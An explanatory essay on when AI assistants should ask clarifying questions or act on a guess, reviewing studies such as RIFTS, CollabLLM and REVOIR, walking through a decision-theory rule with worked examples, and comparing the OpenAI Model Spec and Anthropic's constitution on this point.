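*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also followed up about 16 times as often as the models.

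Those ratios compare users with models, which have different roles. Users make the requests, and the study counts "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up. In a third set of conversations, people played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the models' rate isn't low by that standard. The gap in follow-ups is more informative, because users followed up only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Corrections and rewordings made up about 23% of users' turns with models and 7% with people, although the tasks weren't identical.

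Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding right after an earlier one than at the start of a conversation. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance was 0.30 after an earlier one and 0.12 at the start. In Bing Chat, it was 0.32 and 0.08. One misunderstanding may cause the next, but some requests may just be hard to get right. If so, asking a question early would prevent fewer failures than these figures suggest.

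The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. They trained a model to forecast, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to repair, clarify or follow up, and counted a request as needing a question if the model predicted any of these. Assistant models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% on the test, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the requests that needed one. The forecasts are a rough guide to which requests needed a question, since the forecasting model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the researchers kept only the predictions that were both correct and most confident.

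Some newer products, including several deep research agents, ask questions before they start. These agents can spend half an hour reading web pages and writing a report, so a wrong guess wastes a lot of time. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these products on research requests with details removed. A simulated user held the missing details and answered the questions. About 11% of the questions from OpenAI's product matched something the user wanted, and its questions together uncovered 7% of the user's hidden wishes. For Alibaba's Qwen product, the figures were 9% and 6%. Some of the unmatched questions could still have been reasonable, because part of the list of hidden wishes came from the guide for scoring the finished reports, and real users may not hold all of those wishes.

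### Why a guess beats a question in training

Developers commonly train assistants on comparisons. A rater picks the best of two or more replies to a request, and training makes similar replies more likely. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that this procedure teaches models to guess.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the parent's request for a cheap family trip. One is a complete itinerary, and the other is a question about whether anyone needs step-free access. The rater isn't the parent, doesn't know about the wheelchair, and never sees the plan that would follow the answer. The rater prefers the itinerary because it already looks useful, while the question has produced nothing yet.

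Suppose the itinerary scores 6 out of 10, the question alone scores 2, and the step-free plan that would follow the question scores 9. The itinerary wins by 6 to 2 if only the first reply is judged. But asking leads to a better result by the end of the conversation, 9 to 6, minus something for the parent's time. In Herlihy and colleagues' terms, training maximizes the usefulness of a single reply, whereas the user cares how useful the whole conversation is.

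Raters can also mislead a model because their preferences differ from users'. They have to imagine what the user wanted, and they may favor long, detailed answers that they don't have to use.

Many developers train on comparisons with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair of replies:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

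Here *w* is the preferred reply and *l* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't favor answering over asking, so the model learns to guess if the raters pick the itinerary and to ask if they pick the question.

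Shaikh and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias against questions in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of synthetic comparisons. Questions appeared in 18.4% of the rejected replies and 13.8% of the preferred ones. They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on this data with DPO and tested it at ten points during training. Its grounding acts coincided less with those of people in the same conversations as training went on (correlations with training length ranged from −0.70 to −0.89).

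That result concerns when the model asked. It asked for clarification in 0.5% of messages before DPO and 0.9% by the end, a difference too small to interpret. In a separate set of models trained on preferences from real people, grounding acts became 12% less frequent on average with DPO and 7% less frequent with PPO, another algorithm. With both algorithms, the models' agreement with people about when to use these acts fell by around 40%. Preference training therefore seems to have damaged the models' timing more than it reduced how often they asked.

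Raters' preferences are also unlikely to be the only cause. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations, and in one common set the assistant asks a question in only 12% of the examples. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) add that models tend to follow instructions even without being taught to, probably because the text they first learn from contains so many how-to articles. Changing raters' preferences would not remove either influence.

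### Telling a model to ask

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ask, but this can produce too many questions. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to keep the conversation going with follow-ups. The share of its messages with a follow-up rose from 11% to 42%, well above the 28% for people. The model agreed somewhat better with people about when to follow up, but its few clarifications matched theirs no better than chance.

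Herlihy and colleagues compared two instructions for GPT-4, using simulated users who wanted a movie that met up to four conditions but stated only some of them. Telling the model to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behavior. Telling it to ask about important factors only when the user hadn't specified them led to better recommendations when the request included few of the conditions. But for those requests, it tended to ask more than three questions at once, which the researchers class as interrogation. The test didn't penalize the extra questions because the simulated users answered everything patiently.

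The other remedy chooses an instruction for each request. It needs a record of past conversations, rated by how well they turned out. For a new request, a program finds the five most similar past requests, averages how well each type of reply worked (answering, hedging or asking, for example), and gives the model the instruction for the best type. This did slightly better than the fixed instruction and works with a model that developers can't retrain, but it depends on future users resembling past ones.

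The RIFTS paper took a similar approach, telling the assistant to ask only when a forecasting model predicted trouble. This raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 54% on the paper's test, at least 27 points above every model without this help. Some of that gain comes from how the test was built, because a forecasting model of the same design had selected the requests.

### Judging a question by what follows it

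If the problem is that a clarifying question is judged before anyone has answered it, the obvious fix is to judge it afterward. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) did this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, using short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had answered each Google question, and their answers sometimes differed because they had interpreted it differently. The researchers treated each distinct answer as the one a separate user wanted.

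For each question, the model being trained wrote six clarifying questions, and another version of it wrote a direct answer. A user simulator replied to each clarifying question, playing each user in turn, and a model then gave its final answer. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and the direct answer was scored the same way. DPO then trained the model to prefer whichever scored higher, with ties going to the direct answer.

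Suppose four people ask who won the football final, and two of them mean soccer. A direct answer can satisfy at most two, for a score of 0.5. If asking "Which kind of football?" leads to the right answer for three of them, the question scores 0.75 and becomes the preferred reply.

The researchers measured how well the final answers covered the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 models that always asked scored 36.5 after training with a judge of later turns and 30.9 after training with an ordinary judge of single replies. A model that had only imitated example questions scored 31.5, so the ordinary judge hadn't helped. The other two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, scored 4 to 5 points higher when trained with a judge of later turns than with a judge of single replies.

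The researchers also trained models to decide whether to ask or answer, with less success. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 12% of questions before the preference training and about 56% afterward. That is close to the 60% of test questions that human annotators considered ambiguous, but the model often asked about the wrong ones. Its choices matched the annotators' labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random.

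Some of those mismatches may have been useful. Asking improved the answers even to unambiguous questions, perhaps because the simulated user had access to the right answer and its replies contained hints, although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright. A real user who had asked a clear question would more likely be annoyed by the extra step. The scoring didn't penalize that annoyance, so asking beat a direct answer if it helped even one more simulated user.

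*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) started from conversations in which the right next move was already known. If the assistant had asked a question, a large model wrote a direct answer as the losing reply, and if the assistant had answered, the large model wrote a question. Each pair therefore contrasted asking with answering, rather than a good answer with a slightly worse one.

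They then let the model practice:

1. The model writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it is a question or an answer.
2. If that is the wrong move, the reply becomes the losing one in its pair.
3. If it is the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. If the answer is close enough to the correct one, the whole exchange becomes the winner. Otherwise it becomes the loser.
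5. DPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

In a test on company finances, one question was about a firm's total liabilities but didn't specify the year. A model trained only to imitate examples picked 2019 and answered $909. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and correctly answered $1,305.

The table shows how removing parts of the method affected results after training on 50 conversations. The first score weights asking and answering equally, so a model can't do well by always answering. The second measures the quality of the model's answers after it asked a question.

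| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Fixed pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| Adding the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Adding simulated conversations (full method) | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Having the model practice on its own replies brought the largest gain on both scores. Playing out the conversation hardly changed when the model chose to ask, but it further improved the answers that followed. The benefits shrank with more data. With 250 conversations, imitation scored 86.9 for choosing whether to ask and the full method scored 89.6. On a reading comprehension test with 100 conversations, imitation was slightly better at choosing whether to ask. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method depends on the labels in its examples, so if annotators marked needless questions as correct, the model would learn to ask them.

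Both methods depend on knowing the correct answer. An essay or a travel plan has no single correct version, and the user may want to revise it several times. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses this by scoring whole conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation in several ways, and the reward is

reward for a reply = average of R(whole conversation, given the user's goal)

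where R is a score for how well a complete conversation served the goal. A question gets a high reward if it tends to lead to good conversations, even when its benefit arrives many turns later. The same rule can reward a rough draft that helps the user notice a preference, so it doesn't favor questions as such.

In the deep research test by Luo and colleagues, 18% of the questions from *CollabLLM* matched something the user wanted, and they uncovered 13% of the hidden wishes. Both commercial products did worse. Adding *CollabLLM*'s questions as a step before Qwen's research agent raised the score for the finished reports from 39.4 to 41.9.

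### Rewarding useful questions

Playing out the rest of the conversation takes a lot of computation when the task is long. In software work, an agent may take 30 steps to fix one bug, and a failed fix doesn't show which question was at fault. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore rewarded qualities that make a question useful and used successful fixes only as the final test.

To find those qualities, they took bug reports from real software projects and removed different kinds of information. An agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given complete reports and 23.7% when given incomplete ones. Error messages and similar evidence of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, though the estimates for the different kinds of information overlapped. They also compared questions that the complete report could answer with those it couldn't. The answerable questions tended to request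 something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message, rather than ask about the program's internal state.

They turned these findings into a reward with four parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

- whether the report had left the answer out
- whether the questions were specific to this bug, not reusable templates
- whether the complete report contained the answer
- how much the requested kind of information usually affects success

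The final reward is the average of the four. The checks run in order, and a set of questions that fails one gets zero and skips the rest. Without the first check, a model could score well on the third by asking for facts it already had. For example, if it were told that a build fails with exit code 1, it could ask what exit code the build returns.

The trained model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model in the table wrote questions for 250 incomplete reports, a simulated user answered them, and the same agent then tried to fix the bugs.

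| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, so its main advantage is asking 41% fewer questions. In one case, users got unexpected spaces in PDF files. The trained model asked for a screenshot, while GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting software's internal spacing, which few users would know. In another case, the trained model asked nothing, while GPT-5 Nano asked only for facts already in the report and GPT-5 asked only questions that the complete report couldn't answer.

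Imitating good questions wasn't enough, since a model trained only to do that fixed 24.2% of the bugs. Full training without the answerability check gave almost the same result (24.4%), and full training without the weighting by importance gave 32.0%. Even the fully trained model asked too many questions, since the complete reports answered only about 37% of them.

Luo and colleagues used a similar approach for deep research. They shortened 50 detailed requests and built a graph of the wishes left out, showing which questions make sense only after others. Following different paths through the graph gave them 2,347 turns of example dialogue. The first stage of training rewarded the model for questions close in meaning to a wish that came next in the graph. In the second stage, a simulated user replied, and the model lost points for repeating itself or straying from the subject. It received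 a full bonus for asking one thing at a time, half for asking two, and none for asking more.

After training, 36% of the model's questions matched a hidden wish, and its questions uncovered 27% of the wishes. The figures for OpenAI's product were 11% and 7%. Reports from OpenAI's agent scored 44.9 with the trained model's questions, 40.3 with the product's own questions and 36.6 with none. The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, which favors the trained model. On a collection from mostly different fields, the trained model raised the report quality score only from 52.8 to 55.7, and *CollabLLM* did slightly better.

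Without the penalties, the model asked more repetitive and off-topic questions, and the share of its questions that matched a hidden wish fell from 36% to 13%. Reports improved as the limit rose from three rounds of questions to nine, then got slightly worse at twelve. The model always used every round it was allowed, so it never learned to decide whether a request needed any questions.

### Hiding details on purpose

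The most direct way to reward a model for recovering missing information is to remove some deliberately and count how much the model recovers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate facts, such as the color of a car. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 of these facts and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image.

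The assistant, Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It could question a simulated user who had the full description but never volunteered anything, and it then wrote its own description of the image. A judge checked that description for each hidden fact. The reward was

recovered share = hidden facts in the final description / all hidden facts

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favored attempts that scored above the average for that request and discouraged those that scored below it. Most attempts include the facts that are easy to guess, so those facts hardly affect the comparison. The assistant therefore learns mainly from questions that uncover something it couldn't have guessed.

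When the assistant could ask one question per hidden fact, training raised the share of facts it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so training had improved its questioning rather than its guessing. Training also made its questions longer by at least 22 words on average, which probably accounts for part of the gain. In tests where the assistant could decide when to stop, the trained version's advantage shrank to between 6 and 17 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of both sides' messages.

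The improvement carried over to people in a study with 76 participants. Each participant described a photograph and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked, and then the assistant wrote the final description for an image generator. The trained version produced images closer to the photograph, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image compared with 4.9. They also spent less time on each image (440 seconds compared with 534), even though the conversations contained more words (267 compared with 195). Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted, as the parent planning a trip might have to.

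The assistant in that study kept asking until the participant stopped it. When the researchers let it decide for itself in simulations, the untrained model rarely asked. The trained versions asked far more but still stopped too early, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden fact. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. That version did no better with impatient users than the one trained with patient users. Training had always fixed the number of questions or left it to the user, so neither version had practiced deciding when another question was worth asking.

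## When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that can ask good questions still has to decide whether a particular request needs one. By a simple rule from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, it should ask when it expects the answer to save the user more trouble than the question causes. Applying the rule is harder, because the assistant has to estimate both amounts.

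### The basic rule

Suppose the assistant's likeliest reading of the parent's request is right with probability *p*. A wrong guess costs the parent *L* minutes, and a question costs *c* minutes. If the assistant guesses, the parent loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the parent loses *c*, assuming for now that the answer settles everything. The assistant should therefore ask when

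(1 − p)L > c

or, equivalently, when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose the parent wants a draft itinerary, a wrong draft wastes five minutes, and a question takes half a minute to read and answer. The confidence threshold is then 0.9. If the assistant is 80% sure that the family has a car, it should ask, because guessing would waste a minute on average. If it is 95% sure, it should guess, because guessing would waste only 15 seconds on average.

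Now suppose the assistant is about to book a nonrefundable hotel, and a mistake would take the parent 200 minutes of phone calls and rearranging to fix. The assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.75% sure. It can hardly tell 99% from 99.75% for a family it has just met, so in practice it should confirm anything that could ruin the booking. Near the threshold, overconfidence changes the decision. An assistant that thinks it is 95% sure about the car, but is right only 80% of the time, will guess when asking would have taken half as much of the parent's time on average.

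*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind this rule to work on decision theory in the 1960s. The value of information is the amount it adds to the expected result of a later decision. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that offers help. Its example, LookOut, read email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling, and went ahead when it was high. The rule above gives the threshold between asking and going ahead. The threshold between doing nothing and asking matters less once somebody has made a request, since doing nothing is then rarely the best choice.

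### When the answer may not settle the matter

The parent may not know the answer. If the parent can answer with probability *a*, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, the question removes only that share of the expected loss. The assistant should ask when

a(1 − p)L > c

With *p* at 0.8 and *L* at five minutes, the half-minute question is worth asking only if there is more than a 50% chance that the parent can answer it. "Do you have a car?" easily meets that threshold, but "Would the children prefer a lake or a city?" may not if nobody has asked the children.

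An answer can also settle only part of the doubt. Let *q* be the probability, averaged over the possible answers, that the assistant's best guess will be right after it hears one. The condition becomes

(q − p)L > c

Suppose a wrong guess wastes five minutes and a question takes 30 seconds. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.6 to 0.75 saves 45 seconds on average, so it is worth asking. A question that raises it from 0.8 to 0.85 saves only 15 seconds, so it is not worth asking. If the assistant would make the same guess whatever the parent said, *q* equals *p* and the question saves no time. Asking it would be over-asking, which means asking for something the assistant already had or that would not have changed the result.

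All three formulas use a single *L*, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 2% of the families who send such a request include a wheelchair user. If the assistant books ordinary hotels for everyone, those families lose 200 minutes each, which averages four minutes across all families. If it books only step-free hotels, the other 98% might each lose the equivalent of two minutes by having less choice, for an average of just under two. An assistant that can't ask should therefore plan for the *less* likely case. Asking is better than either option because it takes only half a minute.

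### Forecasting what an answer would change

An assistant has no table of probabilities for the parent's request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate them during the conversation, without extra training:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as rough probabilities.
2. It drafts a response, rates the draft against each candidate intent, and averages the ratings, giving more weight to likelier intents. This is the expected score for acting now.
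3. It writes several candidate questions. For each one, it picks an intent from the list and forecasts how a user with that intent would answer.
4. It updates the probabilities to fit the forecast answer, drafts a new response and rates that. Averaging over the forecast answers gives the expected score after asking.
5. It subtracts the costs and asks the best question only if the result is higher than for acting now.

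Suppose the list for the parent's request has three entries: driving to a lake (50%), taking a train to a city (30%), and driving somewhere step-free (20%). A plan scores 1 if it fits and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the lake plan has an expected score of 0.6. Asking whether the family will drive raises the expected score to 0.84, while asking about step-free access raises it to 0.76. If each question lowers the score by 0.1, the assistant should ask about driving. If the parent says yes, the lake plan's expected score becomes 0.77. Asking about access would then raise it to 1, so the assistant should ask that too.

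The calculation covers only the candidate intents on the list. If none of them includes a wheelchair, no predicted answer will mention one, and a question about access will seem worthless.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, and on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. In the kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% of unfamiliar users' preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points. Asking less can't explain that lead by itself, so REVOIR's method of tracking what it had learned probably helped. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many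 questions.

Models that simply reasoned before replying did worse at judging when to ask. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it had understood the request.

REVOIR also adapted when users could correct a wrong answer. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, it asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell, though it rose for every other method. If the first answer is right, the user is finished, and if it is wrong, the correction gives the assistant much of the information a question would have. *L* is small when a wrong answer is easy to correct, so guessing first is often the better choice.

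These results come from simulated users. People who checked samples of the factual test agreed with the simulator on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grader on answer quality in 41 of 57. The penalties for asking were also assumed. In the main factual test, questions of up to 100 words and replies of up to 50 words carried no penalty, although even a short question interrupts the user.

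REVOIR considers only the next question, so it can ask too little. Suppose a plan depends on six separate details, the assistant is 95% sure of each, and getting any of them wrong wastes five minutes in total. The chance that all six guesses are right is only about 74%, so guessing wastes 1.3 minutes on average. Confirming one detail saves only about 12 seconds, so a question that takes half a minute doesn't seem worthwhile. But confirming all six in one message that takes a minute would be worthwhile, because it saves the full 1.3 minutes.

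### Information that doesn't matter

Many systems choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. This is easier to calculate than the value of information because the calculation leaves out what the assistant will do with the answer, but it can lead to useless questions. Suppose the assistant thinks the older child is equally likely to be eight or nine, and that the family is 80% likely to have a car. The child's age carries one bit of uncertainty and the car about 0.72 bits, so a system that maximizes information gain asks about the age. But if the plan is the same for either age, only the question about the car can improve it.

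In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' factual test, two methods designed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR when the assistant's first answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, those two methods needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

Information gain works better when the goal contains little besides what the task requires. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. The agent uses software tools, for example to look up an order, and after each result the small model decides whether to ask the customer anything. Its reward was

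reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a written statement of what the customer really wants. Both terms are averages over the words (strictly, word fragments) of that statement, so long goals don't count for more than short ones. If the average rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the reward is 0.3, which means that each fragment of the true goal became about 1.35 times as probable. Staying silent earns exactly zero, and a question that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward.

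The simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. The model could have earned rewards for asking something like "Can you tell me more?" if the customer had been more forthcoming. Deng and colleagues trained the model only on shopping tasks, then tested it on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Source of questions | Tasks completed (average of shopping and airline) | Clarifying turns per task | Total steps |
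|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained model | 14.9% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained to please a judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 | 25.1 |

The gains in the table are small. On the airline tasks, the trained model beat asking nothing by three percentage points, or about one and a half tasks out of 50. Across five agents, training on information gain raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. The results for the other two models are at least as useful, because they show that questions can fail to help or even do harm. Questions that a judge rated highly helped slightly with shopping but cut airline success from 14.3% to 8.0%.

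This reward doesn't account for the customer's time. A question that makes the goal slightly clearer is rewarded no matter how tiresome it is to answer, so a developer who wants to apply the ask-or-guess rule would have to subtract *c* from the reward.

### Between asking and guessing

An assistant can often do better than either a bare question or a silent guess. It can state its assumption in a short note and carry on, which gives the parent a chance to correct it. With *s* for the reading time, *d* for the chance that the parent catches a mistake in time and *r* for the cost of fixing it then, the expected cost is

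s + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L]

The next table assumes that the note takes six seconds to read, the parent catches 80% of wrong assumptions, and fixing one takes a minute. A question still takes half a minute.

| Situation | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, mistake costs 5 minutes | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 95% sure, mistake costs 5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
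| 95% sure, mistake costs 200 minutes | 10.00 | 2.14 | 0.50 |

For a draft, stating the assumption is slightly better than asking in the first case and better than guessing silently in both cases. For the expensive booking, the 20% of mistakes that the parent misses are too costly. A note stating the assumption also helps little if it appears after the assistant has paid. To reduce *L*, the assistant has to show the assumption while the parent can still change it.

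Offering two versions covers the two most likely readings but gives the user more to read. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance the parent would be happiest with a lake and a 35% chance with a city, and a wrong plan wastes five minutes. A single guess wastes two minutes on average. If the parent is only 40% likely to know which they want, asking takes an average of 1.7 minutes, because the assistant will often have to guess anyway. Offering two short plans that take an extra minute to compare uses an average of 1.25 minutes, so it is the best choice here.

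The assistant can also give a partial answer and put the question at the end. It might describe three towns with cheap family rooms, then ask whether anyone needs step-free access before it chooses a hotel. This lowers *c*, because the parent gets something useful straight away and can see why the question matters. It also keeps *L* low, as long as the finished part doesn't depend on the missing detail. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to build on their own early guesses, so if the assistant settles on a hotel in the partial answer without saying so, the later correction could be harder.

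### What questions cost users

Applying the rule requires a value for *c*, and half a minute is only an illustration. Time is the easiest part of *c* to measure, while annoyance and the risk that somebody gives up are harder to express in minutes. Good questions can save time overall, as they did for the people describing photographs in Pranav M R and colleagues' study.

*An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) gives some idea of these costs. In the study, people searched for products by answering a system's questions. Most kept going until they reached the product, often answering more than ten questions, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. More than a tenth of the answers contradicted the description of the target product. Wrong answers like these lower *q*, which makes a question worth less.

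In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and other colleagues found that good clarifying questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones made things worse than asking none. An assistant that asks bad questions can therefore leave people worse off, in addition to wasting the half-minute. A search system's questions about a product are simpler to answer than an assistant's questions about a holiday or a piece of software, so people may tolerate a different number of questions from an assistant.

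The cost of a question probably depends on what came before it, which a fixed *c* doesn't account for. The parent may not mind one question before a long piece of work, but may resent a fourth, or any question whose answer is already in the conversation.

Being asked could also change how people write their next request, but the evidence on this is indirect. A parent who has had to answer a question about access might mention the wheelchair next time. Dunn and Cai's participants picked up their partner's level of detail, which suggests that specific questions could encourage specific requests. But if an assistant reliably asks, a parent who leaves out a detail has to send a short reply rather than deal with a ruined plan, so writing less and waiting for the questions becomes a reasonable habit. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant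 that asks or one that guesses, then give everyone the same new task and count the requirements in their opening messages.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule that models should ask clarifying questions when necessary, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the edition covered by his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The new wording added stating assumptions, which is one of the intermediate options.

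That rule was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document. In the October 2025 edition, context or a user's history can implicitly override a guideline (OpenAI, 2025), so an assistant could ask less after a user had shown impatience with questions. The same edition gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants. This is close to estimating *L*, since wrongly deleting the files may be harder to undo than sorting them into the wrong folders.

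The October 29, 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec relies less on detailed rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped much of its style guidance and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document.

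The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec limits how freely a model may guess at a user's intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." If someone asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the person has made. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request where possible, and check with users when they might not stand by a request on reflection.

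The new edition also covers memory, which can let an assistant fill a gap without asking. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists several of its principles. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences never outrank explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or the action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

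The ask-or-guess rule also favors asking in the invoice case. If the invoice is for $2,000 and the agent is 99% sure that the new details are genuine, paying without asking loses $20 on average, while asking takes half a minute. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they help little with hard cases. This example seems open to the same objection. A harder case would be a $15 invoice from a supplier that changes banks often.

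Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains reasons and leaves more to the model's judgment than the Model Spec does. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Model Spec's focus on principles and rules of action. On incomplete requests, the two documents largely agree that the model should look beyond the literal words without replacing the user's judgment with its own. Neither gives a number for how sure a model should be before it guesses. A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behavior. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that models from three developers followed their own developers' rules only about 64% to 82% of the time.

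### Control and burden

The main argument for asking is that it leaves the decision with the user. Some choices matter to people even when the assistant would have guessed correctly. A parent may want to choose which grandparent the family visits, however predictable the choice is. The rule can include this as a benefit *b* from being consulted:

(1 − p)L + b > c

For the grandparents, *b* may be large enough to justify a question however confident the assistant is. It may be negative for the choice between two similar museums, because the parent delegated the planning to stop making such decisions.

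The main argument for intent inference, in which the assistant works out the unstated part of a request from context and typical wishes, is that people use assistants to save effort, and answering questions takes effort. Questions can also intrude on privacy. A parent who would rather not discuss a child's disability may prefer an assistant that marks which hotels are step-free to one that asks whether anyone in the family uses a wheelchair. With the hotels marked, the parent can still choose a suitable one without explaining why.

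The hardest disagreement is about who bears the burden. Everyone who gets a question spends *c* answering it, but only people whose needs differ from the assistant's guess lose *L*. Suppose two of 100 families include a wheelchair user, a question about access takes half a minute to answer, and a wrong booking wastes 20 minutes. Asking every family takes 50 minutes in total and not asking wastes 40, so the rule favors guessing. But two families then lose 20 minutes each to save the other 98 half a minute each, and the same two are likely to lose out again the next time an assistant plans for the typical user. A developer who thinks this is unfair has reason to have the assistant ask, even when guessing takes less time on average.

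## When agents should stop and ask during long tasks

An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Some agents work for minutes or hours on a single request, which makes both wrong guesses and questions more disruptive.

In a long task, an agent's later work builds on its early guesses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second step would have saved nearly all of that work. In the ask-or-guess rule, *L* grows with every action the agent takes before somebody notices the mistake.

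The user may be busy or away when an agent asks a question. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW* that a question interrupts the user's other work and can hold up the job until they reply, and that frequent questions may reduce their trust. A developer who starts an agent and goes to lunch might not see its question for an hour.

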